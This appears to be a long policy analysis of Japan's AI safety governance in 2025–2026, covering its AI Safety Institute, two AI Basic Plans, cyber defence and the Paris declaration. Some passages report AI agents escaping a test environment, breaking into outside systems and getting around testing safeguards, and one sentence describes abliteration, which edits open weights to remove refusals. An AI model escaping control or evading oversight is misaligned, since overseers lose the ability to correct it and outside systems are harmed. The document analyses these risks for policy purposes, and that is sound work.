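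The weapons tests are a change from 2025, when the government's study group left such weapons to the national security ministries. Officials have now named a mechanism, a measure and the body that is to carry it out, which answers four of the five questions for CBRN misuse. The fifth, on duties for developers, remains open pending the revision of the law. The same short list includes copyright and biological weapons, and a team of 60 cannot build everything at once, which raises the question of what to build first. Experts whom the Cabinet Office consulted in March asked it to set priorities.

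Officials describe their approach as combining the best of three models: government testing as in Britain and the United States, law as in the EU, and open research communities as in Singapore, Canada and South Korea. In Japan, companies and the state build benchmarks together, and the government uses them to evaluate AI. Murakami (2026) presented one such project in *JAI-Trust* in May. The economy ministry's categories for these benchmarks include bias, disinformation, leaks, jailbreaks, security, agents and robotics. Companies are good partners for most of these because they know which faults trouble their customers, but few Japanese companies have reason to build a test for pathogen design.

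The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a partner institute, is also developing continuous testing. On 14 October 2026 it announced work with Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet on a platform that automatically puts borderline questions to generative AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). They hope to run it from the next fiscal year. Developers can train a model to pass a fixed test, but a stream of new questions is harder to prepare for.

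### Agents, deception and autonomy in the institute's own writing

The institute mentions AI agents a few times in the 2025 status report, mainly as a fast-growing technology that may create new safety problems and require new evaluation methods. It does not describe those problems or discuss models that deceive their evaluators, act on their own goals or escape human control.

The institute cites ten possible future risks that the OECD listed in November 2024, and highlights the danger that governance may not keep pace with AI. The OECD's list also includes harm from inadequate methods of aligning AI systems with people's preferences and values, which the institute groups with other items under the phrase "technical risks".

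The institute's security publications mostly concern attacks on AI systems. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, from March 2025, collects attack methods from the research literature. In a January 2026 book on incident response, the institute assumes that accidents will happen and explains how to limit the damage, which would be useful whatever the cause. Its other main publication of early 2026 was a pair of guides for companies appointing a chief AI officer.

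The plans for 2026 give more attention to AI agents, with a guide for agents and a tool for testing their particular risks. How well this work addresses catastrophic risk depends largely on which risks the institute chooses. The ministry's plan does not distinguish between an agent that leaks a customer's address and one that copies itself to another server, both of which count as insecure. The Cabinet Office's roadmap includes a label for the arrival of AGI, for which the study group had found no applicable law in 2025, but the evaluations it names all concern misuse or infringement by people.

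Murakami's May 2026 slides give the institute the mission of preventing events that threaten national security, including harm to people's lives and property from the development and spread of AI. That mission is broad enough to cover either kind of catastrophe. The July overview, written for foreign readers, lists only the three older roles.

### The British comparison

Takaichi and her party both used the British institute as their benchmark. Britain founded it in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when its work shifted towards cyberattacks, chemical weapons and crime. Most of the figures below come from the Cabinet Office's comparison.

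| | Japan AISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Secretariat in the IPA, under a council of twelve ministries and agencies | Research organisation inside the science ministry |
| Hold over developers | None | Access depends on developers' agreement |
| Staff | 31 (April 2026) | More than 200, about 90 of them specialists (2025) |
| Staff target | 60, then 100 by fiscal 2028 | 300 |
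| Money | 380 million yen, then 8.8 billion yen, in two supplementary budgets | £100 million at the start, about 20 billion yen |
| Frontier models | Misuse tests planned | Publishes its own test results |

The American institute is closer in size to Japan AISI. The Cabinet Office put it at about 30 people, using 2024 figures, and Japan AISI at about 60. The American institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, so a small staff does not by itself explain why Japan had none. The leading developers are American, and an American agency has easier access to them.

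British testers publish a kind of result that Japan AISI has not yet produced. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes their findings on a newer version of Mythos. They tested it in two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a tester tries to break into. It completed one range in six out of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three out of ten. Such results show a government how fast the danger is growing, which a checklist for companies cannot do. In July 2025, Britain also started a fund with Canada, worth about 3 billion yen, for research on keeping advanced AI under human control and in line with human values.

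Even so, the British institute depends on goodwill. Its website, which carries its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), describes it as a research organisation. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

In September 2026, Anthropic left the UK's safety testing body out of its pre-release testing for the first time, while American organisations took part, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Reports followed that the White House had restricted British access. In October, Britain's AI minister confirmed that the country would keep early access to the latest American models, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

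Even if Japan hired 200 people, it could face the same refusal, with less of a record to bargain with. It can, however, offer developers a large market, and the November proposals would let the government use that market as leverage by imposing duties on foreign providers.

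## The two AI Basic Plans, December 2025 and July 2026

Japan AISI follows the AI Basic Plan, which sets out the Cabinet's instructions to every ministry on AI. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026. Cyberattack was the only grave risk named in the first plan. The second also named terrorism with CBRNE weapons, and added tests of frontier models and a national programme against AI-enabled hacking. Neither plan deals with AI systems that escape human control.

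### A plan to catch up

The Cabinet began the first plan by admitting that Japan had fallen behind. It said that people did not yet use AI much in daily life or at work, that investment trailed the major economies and even some smaller ones, and that the gap was growing every year. Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) also reported the warning about the growing gap.

The drafters blamed weak development on weak use. Basic research and practical application are unusually close together in AI, they argued, so a country that hardly uses the technology will struggle to build it. If companies and ministries use more AI, they generate data and run into problems, and developers can build better systems from both. Four policies follow from this argument:

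1. **Adopt AI.** Civil servants use it first, local governments follow, and subsidies help small companies.
2. **Create AI.** The state supports data centres, chips, Japanese-language data and models, with a special interest in robots and other "physical AI".
3. **Enhance AI trustworthiness.** The government writes guidelines, strengthens Japan AISI and takes a lead in international rules.
4. **Collaborate with AI.** Ministries study the effects on jobs, retrain workers and change what schools teach.

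Under this plan, as translated by the Cabinet Office, Japan's competitive edge is to be "Trustworthy AI", built on good industrial and medical data and a national reputation for reliability. Trustworthiness is therefore a selling point as well as a safety goal.

### Risk as a source of public anxiety

The first chapter covers risk in two short paragraphs. The technical risks include misjudgement and hallucination (plausible but false output). The social risks include bias, crime, excessive dependence, breaches of privacy and copyright, environmental burdens and misinformation. The example given for national security is cyberattack. The Japanese text also lists insecurity over jobs and the economy, which the English translation omits.

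The drafters then explained that these risks matter because they make people anxious, and anxious people are slow to try AI. They concluded that the government has to identify risks promptly and dispel the anxiety. This reasoning gives priority to harms the public already knows about, because a danger few people have heard of causes little anxiety, even if it threatens many lives.

The measures reflect this. The first of six domestic items on governance has officials study deepfakes and their effects on daily life under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. Another supports tools that recognise AI-generated content. Only one item deals directly with a grave risk. It has the police and the communications ministry respond to cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes that use AI. Above the list, the drafters add that AI-assisted attacks are becoming a new cybersecurity problem, and promise "appropriate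 measures" without describing them.

The AI Strategic Headquarters approved the plan on 19 December at a ten-minute meeting. According to the minutes, the communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said Japan had to avoid relying too heavily on foreign generative AI. He listed his ministry's contributions as Japanese training data, evaluation technology, the Hiroshima AI Process, AI security and tools against misinformation.

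### What the guidelines ask of companies

At the same meeting, the headquarters adopted the guidelines that Article 13 of the Act requires. Under the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), companies, research institutes, public bodies and citizens are each to work out what is appropriate for their own position, rather than follow a single standard. They are guided by ten elements that closely match the ten principles of the 2024 business guidelines.

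Three of the elements touch on the gravest risks:

- **Human-centricity** includes a rule that a person should make the final decision on the scope and conditions of AI use. A manager who lets an agent run code on the company's servers has made that decision. The rule does not cover what should happen if the agent then goes beyond its permissions.
- **Safety** means that AI use does not harm people's lives, bodies or property. In a footnote, the headquarters extends this to the harm that deepfakes do to a person's freedom and honour.
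- **Security** covers AI that behaves unexpectedly or shuts down, but only as a result of malicious manipulation. An AI system can escape control without anyone having tampered with it.

The more detailed requests to companies come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. Companies should assess the risk that criminals will misuse their AI for cyberattacks or fraud, and they should prevent "unintended operations or malfunctions". That phrase could cover an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it, but the headquarters used it in a sentence about hallucination, bias and fake videos. The headquarters also called misinformation a "serious risk" and asked developers to work on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated material. The requests cover CBRN weapons only indirectly, through a footnote that gives the Hiroshima code of conduct as an example of the norms companies should use.

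In a footnote, the headquarters also calls it desirable to combine a company's own tests with independent ones. Research institutes that are not businesses need to follow the detailed requests only when they supply their AI to others. In 2016, officials proposed a similar exemption for research that had no connection to an outside network.

The headquarters' one extra request of businesses whose AI has "significant social impact" is that they consider ways to return benefits to the owners of intellectual property. Lawmakers elsewhere have used such thresholds to require safety tests of the most powerful models.

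### Why the Cabinet revised the plan so soon

The government had planned the revision before it finished the first plan. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of "Japan's AI Basic Plan"* promises annual revisions for the time being. Prime Minister Takaichi wanted one sooner, and at the December meeting she told Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, to expand the plan by the following summer with investment targets, institutional reform, training and a data strategy. A Cabinet Office discussion paper of April 2026 quotes the order, in which she gave the speed of change in AI as her reason and mentioned no particular danger.

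Working groups met in February and March on six themes, including strengthening Japan AISI. In the group on investment, a member argued for spending on specialised business systems instead of racing richer countries to build large models, saying that models would not soon reach anything like AGI and that the extreme acceleration of recent years would not last. The forecast of a slowdown looks wrong so far, at least in hacking, since British testers have since seen a newer version of Claude Mythos complete a simulated attack that no earlier model had completed.

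One member of the group on institutions liked the motto "try it first" but wanted a slower, more careful approach wherever AI could endanger life, health or human rights. The group's summary recommended the motto for only some fields. The Cabinet, however, made it a general principle of the second plan, under which "all entities" are to cultivate the spirit of trying first without fear of imperfection. Organisations are to proceed step by step, but the principle has no exception for dangers to life.

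By summer 2026, the drafters also had to deal with a new technology, agentic AI, which plans, acts, checks the result and revises its plan until it reaches a goal. In the second plan, the government describes AI as changing from a tool that helps draft documents into an entity that can make and carry out decisions for organisations. Among the advances behind this change, it lists "AI creating AI", made possible by AI systems that write software.

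Japanese officials had once treated AI's ability to build other AIs as a danger. In 2016 they asked how anyone could supervise such a system, and in 2023 Japan's prime minister endorsed a G7 code under which developers should watch for models that train other models. In July 2026 the Cabinet mentioned the ability only as a sign of progress.

### Claude Mythos and Project YATA-Shield

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend. Defenders can repair only the flaws they know about, so an attacker who finds one first can exploit it with little resistance for a time. Claude Mythos could find unknown flaws, which speeds up the search for both attackers and defenders.

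Neither the June draft nor the final plan names Mythos, but Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the drafters had it and similar models in mind when they highlighted the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Mythos thus explains much of the plan's new content on cybersecurity, though not the plan's timing, which Takaichi had set four months before the model appeared in April 2026.

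Japanese institutions responded mainly by putting such models to work, as the government and some banks did once they had access to Mythos. The government also drew up a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield, with four main parts:

1. Officials warn the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and transport, to strengthen their defences.
2. Finance and some other sectors try out measures first, and other sectors then copy them.
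3. The state supports the training of specialists.
4. Ministries use frontier models to check the government's own important systems for flaws.

The Cabinet attached further tasks to the package. Officials are to urge software vendors to find and fix flaws early, using frontier models if necessary. They are also to work more closely with foreign governments and AI developers. Japan AISI is to collect information on how good AI models are at hacking and to run its own evaluations. The Cabinet Secretariat leads eleven other ministries and agencies in this work, including the Financial Services Agency, which regulates banks, and the defence and health ministries.

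Hacking by AI gets the most concrete response of any grave risk in either plan. The text describes an agent that finds a weakness, builds an attack, carries it out and corrects its mistakes. The measures suit this threat, because an attacker can't use a flaw that has been repaired. But nearly all of them protect the possible victims, and none affects how developers build or release models that can hack.

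Stronger defences would also help if people lost control of an AI. An AI agent that tries to leave its test environment has to break into other computers, much as a human hacker does, and this would be harder if the owners of those computers had already fixed their security flaws. The drafters did not mention this benefit.

### How the list of risks changed

The second plan keeps the division into technical, social and national security risks, but the examples are different.

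| | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical risks | Misjudgement, hallucination, inappropriate output | Large-scale failures from chains of malfunctions |
| Social risks | Bias, crime, dependence, privacy, copyright, environment, misinformation; jobs in the Japanese text only | Unclear responsibility, effects on jobs |
| National security risks | Cyberattacks | Autonomous cyberattacks |
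| CBRNE terrorism | Absent | One phrase in a list of measures |
| Frontier models | No separate treatment | Evaluation, use in cyber defence, international governance |
| Review of the AI Promotion Act | No promise | A continuing review |

The technical risks became more serious in the second plan. A hallucination misleads one user, but a chain of malfunctions could spread from one company's AI agents to another's and stop a payment system or a port. The government's study group had warned of something similar in February 2025. The second plan names this risk, but none of its measures mentions it.

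The social risks discussed have narrowed to problems that agents make worse. If an agent signs a bad contract, its owner, developer and seller may all deny responsibility, and the Cabinet Office is to keep examining how to divide the liability. Officials also discuss jobs at much greater length than before.

Misinformation is less prominent in the July plan than in the December plan, which included it in the main list of risks. In the English version of the July plan, it appears in a single item, carried over almost word for word from the first plan. The Japanese text that went to the headquarters in July mentions deepfakes in two passages on risk, but the English version omits the word from both.

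The plan's opening pages still treat AI chiefly as an answer to economic decline. According to the plan, AI use and private investment in Japan had fallen further behind those of fast-growing countries by 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) lists four headline aims, all of which concern growth, new ways of working or the use of AI to solve social problems. The messages in Cabinet Office slides from the same month cover adoption, specialised and physical AI, skilled staff and data, and none concern danger.

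### A phrase on CBRNE terrorism

The second plan mentions weapons of mass destruction only once, in a reference to CBRNE terrorism in its item on crime. The National Police Agency, the Cabinet Secretariat and the communications ministry are responsible for that item. The only method it lists is better handling of cyber incidents, which is not suited to countering such weapons.

This mismatch arose when the drafters revised the first plan. The sentence there gives the same method but covers only cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes, for which the method makes sense. In 2026 the drafters inserted the words on terrorism and added the Cabinet Secretariat but left the method unchanged.

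The rest of the plan adds nothing on the subject. Its description of national security risks refers to cyberattacks but does not explain how AI might help someone make a weapon. The health ministry, which would have a central role in an epidemic, is among the twelve bodies working on cybersecurity but is not one of the three responsible for this item. The ministry is also to promote AI for drug discovery. Models that help design medicines can sometimes also help design poisons, but the plan contains no safeguard for that work.

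Even so, the phrase is a change from the study group's 2025 report, which left the subject out of its table of risks. A Cabinet decision has given the police the lead on the subject since July 2026. The more practical work is in the Cabinet Office's plans, under which Japan AISI is to test whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

### Testing models, sharing information and reviewing the law

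In the first plan, the Cabinet asked for technical evaluation of AI models in general and set a staff target for Japan AISI. In the second, it asks the institute to evaluate frontier models "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security". The second plan sets no new staff target, and hacking is the only ability it lists for testing.

The results are to inform laws, guidelines and the work of ministries. The working group's April paper proposed a stronger measure than any in the Cabinet's text. Under the proposal, the institute would give technical advice on policies to prevent the development or distribution of AI that could do serious damage through misuse or malfunction. Such a policy could keep a dangerous model off the market, and covering malfunction would bring it closer to addressing loss of control.

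The plan also calls for "information sharing in times of crisis" as one of the technical capabilities that the government will build around Japan AISI, but does not define a crisis. The April paper gives some idea of what officials had in mind. The institute would collect and assess information on AI incidents and pass it to the national cybersecurity office, the National Security Secretariat and the defence and economy ministries. Officials also wanted a team from government and business that could respond to a serious international incident.

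That arrangement depends on somebody reporting the incident. If a foreign company's agents broke out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did that same month, the company would probably know first, and neither plan obliges it to tell Japan. Officials could ask the company under Article 16, but only after hearing that something was wrong.

The promise to review the AI Promotion Act may prove to be the most important addition. The Cabinet committed to reviewing laws and other rules "proactively and continuously" because frontier models make risks more complex and serious. In the April paper, a member of the working group on institutions had suggested common rules for companies whose size or influence gives them special responsibilities. Four months after the plan, another working group proposed safety duties and penalties for providers of AI above a certain capability.

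The review could also make AI easier to adopt. In several passages the Cabinet promises to rewrite laws and guidelines so that organisations can rebuild their work around AI, and it assigns this task to the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council among others. Officials are therefore reviewing the same rules both to reduce risk and to speed up adoption, and the plan does not specify which aim should prevail when they conflict.

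### From the June draft to the July text

The government published a draft on 19 June. The Cabinet Office's English translation of the draft uses "high-performance AI" throughout, and the English version of the final July text has "highly capable frontier AI" in the same places. At first sight, this makes the final text seem much more concerned with frontier AI than the draft.

This wording changed only in the English. The Japanese text that went to the headquarters in July still uses 高性能ＡＩ, "high-performance AI", although the Cabinet Office had used the loanword for "frontier" in April for the models that Japan AISI would test. The translators seem to have replaced the phrase without checking each sentence, because "high-performance AI semiconductors" in June became "highly capable frontier AI semiconductors" in July.

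The draft already contained the strongest passage on the subject, in which Japan promises to lead international discussions on governing such models. It also had the phrase on CBRNE terrorism, the evaluations by Japan AISI, information sharing in a crisis and the review of the Act. The drafters made only slight changes on frontier governance. They repeated the pledge to check government systems with frontier models, and the translators changed "cyber response capabilities" to "cyber defense capabilities".

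In the weeks before adoption, officials gave the grave risks a new English name but added more on other subjects. The unauthorised use of people's voices, including those of singers and voice actors, was absent in June. It became an example of AI risk in the first chapter and the subject of a new item, under which eight ministries and agencies are to produce guidelines on how civil law applies to it and consider changing the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. Officials also added projected investment figures, a new team in the Cabinet Secretariat for AI and digital reform, and a commitment to more autonomy in AI models.

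### Words that neither plan contains

A search of both plans, in Japanese and English, found no mention of loss of control, AGI or superintelligence. The Japanese word 制御不能, which officials used in 2016 for an uncontrollable AI, does not appear in either plan. Alignment research is also absent, although committees in both houses of the Diet asked the government to promote it when they approved the AI Promotion Act.

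The Japanese term for control, 制御, occurs once in the first plan, in the item on misinformation, and in five passages of the second. In those five, the drafters want control and management that lead to safety, control functions in the design of AI models, technical standards for those functions, guardrails, and the same control functions against misinformation as in the first plan. Engineers could use the commitment on design to build in reliable shutdown or limits on what an agent may do. But the drafters do not describe any failure that these controls should prevent, so a company could comply with a filter for offensive language.

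The Cabinet comes closest to addressing human control in a footnote on three ways of dividing work between people and AI. With a "human in the loop", a person takes part in the task. With a "human on the loop", a person designs and monitors the process while the AI does the work. With a "human in the lead", people control AI as a tool and keep the initiative.

These definitions come from the working group's debate on human abilities. In its April paper, the group warned that companies might put people in the loop only so that somebody could take the blame. It also feared that AI judgements could become so accurate that people could no longer check them, or that managers would trust the AI over the human checker. This is the gradual, passive kind of loss of control. The Cabinet adopted the definitions without the warnings, though it did commit to research on the psychological and social effects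 of AI and to avoiding dependence on it.

The same working group mentioned the singularity, the point at which AI is supposed to surpass human knowledge, as a contrast to a society that values human diversity. The governing Liberal Democratic Party had gone further in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). Its AI subcommittee quoted an interview with Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder whom it credited with popularising the term AGI. Legg called what had happened so far only the prologue to an enormous transformation of human society, and the subcommittee used this to argue for a state designed around AI.

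The second plan includes detailed measures against a different loss of control, in which a foreign supplier cuts off AI services that Japan depends on. The plan calls its goal "AI Sovereignty", which also features in the title of MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). Government, defence and critical infrastructure are to have AI that keeps working if outside services stop, and the state is to avoid depending on one country or company. This aim is reasonable, but it makes the absence of shutdown requirements more noticeable, because operators need a reliable way to stop systems that can survive the loss of a supplier.

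### Five risks compared

For each of five risks, the table applies the five questions to the second plan. The last row also draws on the December guidelines, which remain in force.

| Question | Autonomous cyberattack | Loss of control | Misinformation | Copyright | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the drafters name the risk? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do they describe its mechanism? | Yes: an agent finds a flaw, attacks and adapts | No | Barely: malicious use of generative AI | Barely: infringement by generative AI | Partly: AI replaces some work and supports other work |
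| Do they attach a measure? | Project YATA-Shield; tests by Japan AISI | None aimed at it | Research on detecting AI-generated material | Payment to rights holders; advice services | Surveys, retraining, changes in education |
| Does some body get staff or money? | Twelve bodies share the task; Japan AISI is to grow; no sums | No | Three ministries; no sums | Cabinet Office and others; no sums | Several ministries; support for retraining, but no sums |
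| Does any duty fall on developers? | Voluntary: assess misuse | Voluntary: prevent "unintended operations" of any kind | Voluntary: develop watermarks | Voluntary: explain data sources, consider payment | None |

Loss of control is the only one of the five risks that the drafters do not name. It is technically close to autonomous cyberattack, which they do name, because both involve an agent that acts for long periods without supervision and breaks into computers. The Cabinet prepared for attacks that a person tells an agent to carry out, but left out attacks that an agent starts without being asked.

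The comparison is a little unfair to misinformation and copyright, because the platform law and the Copyright Act give some protection outside the plan.

There are more measures on jobs than their place in the first plan would suggest, but officials also see automation as a remedy for the labour shortage. Their July slides cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working time by an average of 17.2%, equivalent to about 12 million workers. If those savings fell in occupations that already have enough workers, they would mean unemployment, which is presumably why the Cabinet wants surveys before it decides on further measures.

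The plan's general measures, such as guardrails, traceable records, crisis reporting and repaired software, would all be useful if an agent escaped, which could be an argument against a separate entry for loss of control. But hacking is the only ability that the Cabinet has told Japan AISI to measure, so testers would record that a model can break into a server but have no reason to check whether it might do so on its own initiative.

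## 2026: loss of control in Japanese diplomacy and security policy

On 9 November 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi named loss of control as a security challenge at an international meeting, less than four months after the Cabinet adopted a Basic Plan that leaves it out. The same day, governments and companies issued a declaration promising to evaluate models for this risk and to build ways of shutting them down. Japan probably signed it. Neither her statement nor the declaration has so far created a new duty for any developer in Japan.

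### February to June: information security, growth and trust

In February, Takaichi sent a video message to the AI Impact Summit in India, the latest in the series that began at Bletchley. According to *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026), she wanted countries to share a "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" ecosystem that would drive growth and minimise AI's risks. In the Japanese text, she listed information security first among those risks.

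Information security means protecting data and computers against theft, tampering and interruption. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, that is a breach of information security. The term does not cover why the agent broke in or whether its operators could have stopped it.

Takaichi used almost the same sentence in her March message to the countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' web page *AI Diplomacy* has a similar sentence, next to the aim of expanding Japan's AI business abroad.

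Takaichi and French President Emmanuel Macron issued a somewhat broader joint statement on AI on 1 April. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's summary, they wanted closer cooperation on "safety and security" risks that AI models create. The summary gives no examples of these risks, though a model that acts against its operators would count as a safety risk. The leaders were more specific about military AI, which they said could improve precision and efficiency but also raised problems.

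Much of the rest concerned industry: supply chains, start-ups, multilingual models, and an agreement between Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and Current AI, a public-interest foundation. In the full Japanese text, the leaders also set up a regular dialogue between senior officials. It first met in Paris on 19 June, and AI companies from both countries attended one of the two sessions, according to *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026).

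Two days earlier, the G7 leaders had discussed AI over lunch at their summit in Evian, France. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that Macron urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for an international forum where governments could draw up guardrails, and said technology companies should not be responsible for doing so.

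Takaichi described AI and digital technology as the cornerstone of one of Japan's 17 growth strategies and an engine of the world economy. She also stressed the importance of addressing risks appropriately and building a "trustworthy" framework, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). Japanese drafters often use "appropriately" when they have not settled on a measure, as the two Basic Plans show.

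Onishi, a parliamentary vice-minister, also spoke for Japan at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. He listed the spread of false information, violations of privacy and intellectual property, and threats to cybersecurity, and said high-performance AI was making these risks more complex and more serious. In its second Basic Plan, the Cabinet gave much the same reason for reviewing the law. Both statements present frontier AI as worsening familiar risks.

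### The September call that Japan did not join at first

In July, AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into computers outside it. Two months later, a group of national leaders responded to such incidents with an appeal that went well beyond Japan's position.

The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Their text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared on 21 September. They asked for three things:

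- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

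The last request is the most ambitious. A threshold might be a model's ability to copy itself across a network without help. Once a developer's tests showed that ability, governments would meet to decide what to do, instead of waiting for the model to use it.

The first list of signatories to the call included leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and named Japan among the large AI powers that had not signed, along with the United States, China, Britain, France and India. Other leaders could still endorse the call.

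Japan's AI law is one plausible reason the country stayed out. The government had passed the AI Promotion Act a year earlier on the premise that voluntary effort should come before regulation, so publicly demanding mandatory testing would have contradicted its own policy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Canada, Australia and Singapore all signed, though none of them had a law in 2025 requiring such tests of frontier models.

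Japan's diplomatic partnerships may matter more. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the first list. Japan has done most of its AI diplomacy through the G7, where it can point to the Hiroshima AI Process as its own achievement. The leaders who wrote the September call did not mention that process, and they proposed a new institution that could have competed with it.

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the meeting produced a chair's statement on the safety of frontier AI, with a high-level group of specialists as one option. A chair's statement binds the other governments less than a joint declaration because they do not have to agree on its wording.

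Japanese and French officials also discussed AI security in Tokyo on 5 November, at their first talks on communications policy in nearly two years. According to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026), the other topics were mobile networks, quantum technology and young people online.

### Takaichi's statement of 9 November

Macron hosted the Paris meeting four days later, and Takaichi joined by video. She said cutting-edge AI was creating new security challenges, such as loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks. Countries have to cooperate because the effects cross borders, she added, and they should discuss how to promote innovation and handle risks at the same time. This account comes from Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

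This was a clear change from February, when information security had represented AI risk in general. The prime minister now named loss of control, a danger that her Cabinet's plan had left out and that she had raised with the G7 in 2016.

She classed loss of control as a security matter, alongside cyberattack. Japan has Project YATA-Shield to counter cyberattacks, but no ministry has an assignment on loss of control. If officials follow her classification, the subject will probably go to the national security bodies. That could bring money and urgency, but when Japanese advisers left questions about AI and weapons to those bodies in 2023 and 2025, little about them reached the public documents.

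The classification also has a technical drawback. Security agencies are used to looking for an attacker, but a misaligned system may belong to a well-meaning company whose engineers do not know anything is wrong. Finding such a system requires testing the model and monitoring inside the company, which is closer to the work planned for Japan AISI.

### What the Paris declaration asks for

The participants' joint *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattack and CBRN, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

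That phrase gives two causes of loss of control, autonomy and misalignment. An evaluation framework that addressed both would have to test for deception and for escape from a closed environment, which Japan AISI's guides do not cover.

The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold red-teaming protocols and testing tools. They named the international network of AI testing bodies, whose joint testing track Japan leads, as a way to make results comparable.

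Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". The July agents were still under evaluation when they got out, so a promise covering only products on sale would not have applied to them. Japan's own guidelines are less demanding for research that stays inside an institute.

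Another clause covers models whose weights anyone can download. Users can edit those weights so that a model stops refusing harmful requests, a technique known as abliteration. Developers acknowledged this risk and the need to address it without losing the benefits of open models, but they did not promise any particular safeguard. A shutdown mechanism would not help here either, because the developer does not control copies on other people's computers.

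The signatories saw value in sharing timely information about serious cyber and "AI control" incidents and about warning signs. Such sharing would help fill a gap in the second Basic Plan, which does not require anyone to report a crisis. However, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They are also to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA found the declaration weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. A developer can therefore test a model, find that it evades oversight, publish the result and release the model anyway without breaking a specific promise. The companies that made commitments in Seoul in 2024 went further by promising to hold back models that exceeded the companies' own risk thresholds.

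Some of the most important governments and developers also did not sign, including China, Google, Meta and the United States, whose Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed.

### Did Japan sign?

Official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. According to a note, the statement remains open to new endorsements and "is being updated". The Dutch copy, published on the morning of 10 November, lists these six states as well as Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

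News reports used the shorter list. Stanciuc named six countries on the evening of 10 November, and on 11 November Ziegler (2026) reported on the German-language site Sumikai that Takaichi had not signed the final document. The headline, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, translates as "Japan's prime minister calls for more AI safety but does not agree to international rules".

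Japan most likely joined after the first list had gone out, and the two journalists probably worked from that list. The Dutch government had signed the declaration itself, so it had reason to name the other signatories correctly. The wording of its version also follows the host's, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Both include "verification" among the urgent priorities, a word missing from the Canadian copy.

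Japan probably signed, but this is not certain. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, which appears in both the Canadian copy and Stanciuc's report, so it is not simply a longer version of the earlier list.

If Japan did sign the Paris declaration, it accepted a text that counts the September call among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. The declaration was easier for Tokyo to accept than the call because it lists the Hiroshima process first among those efforts, leaves the rules to national authorities and does not propose an international institution to oversee developers.

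Sakana AI's signature matters less for safety than those of the American companies, whose models are much more capable. But no Japanese company joined the Seoul commitments, so Sakana's signature shows some Japanese industry support for promises about frontier risk.

### AI in the revised security documents

The government is also revising the three documents that set Japan's security policy: the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. The current versions date from December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. On 25 November 2026, officials presented an outline of the economic security sections to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, which broadly approved it. The revision was due later that year.

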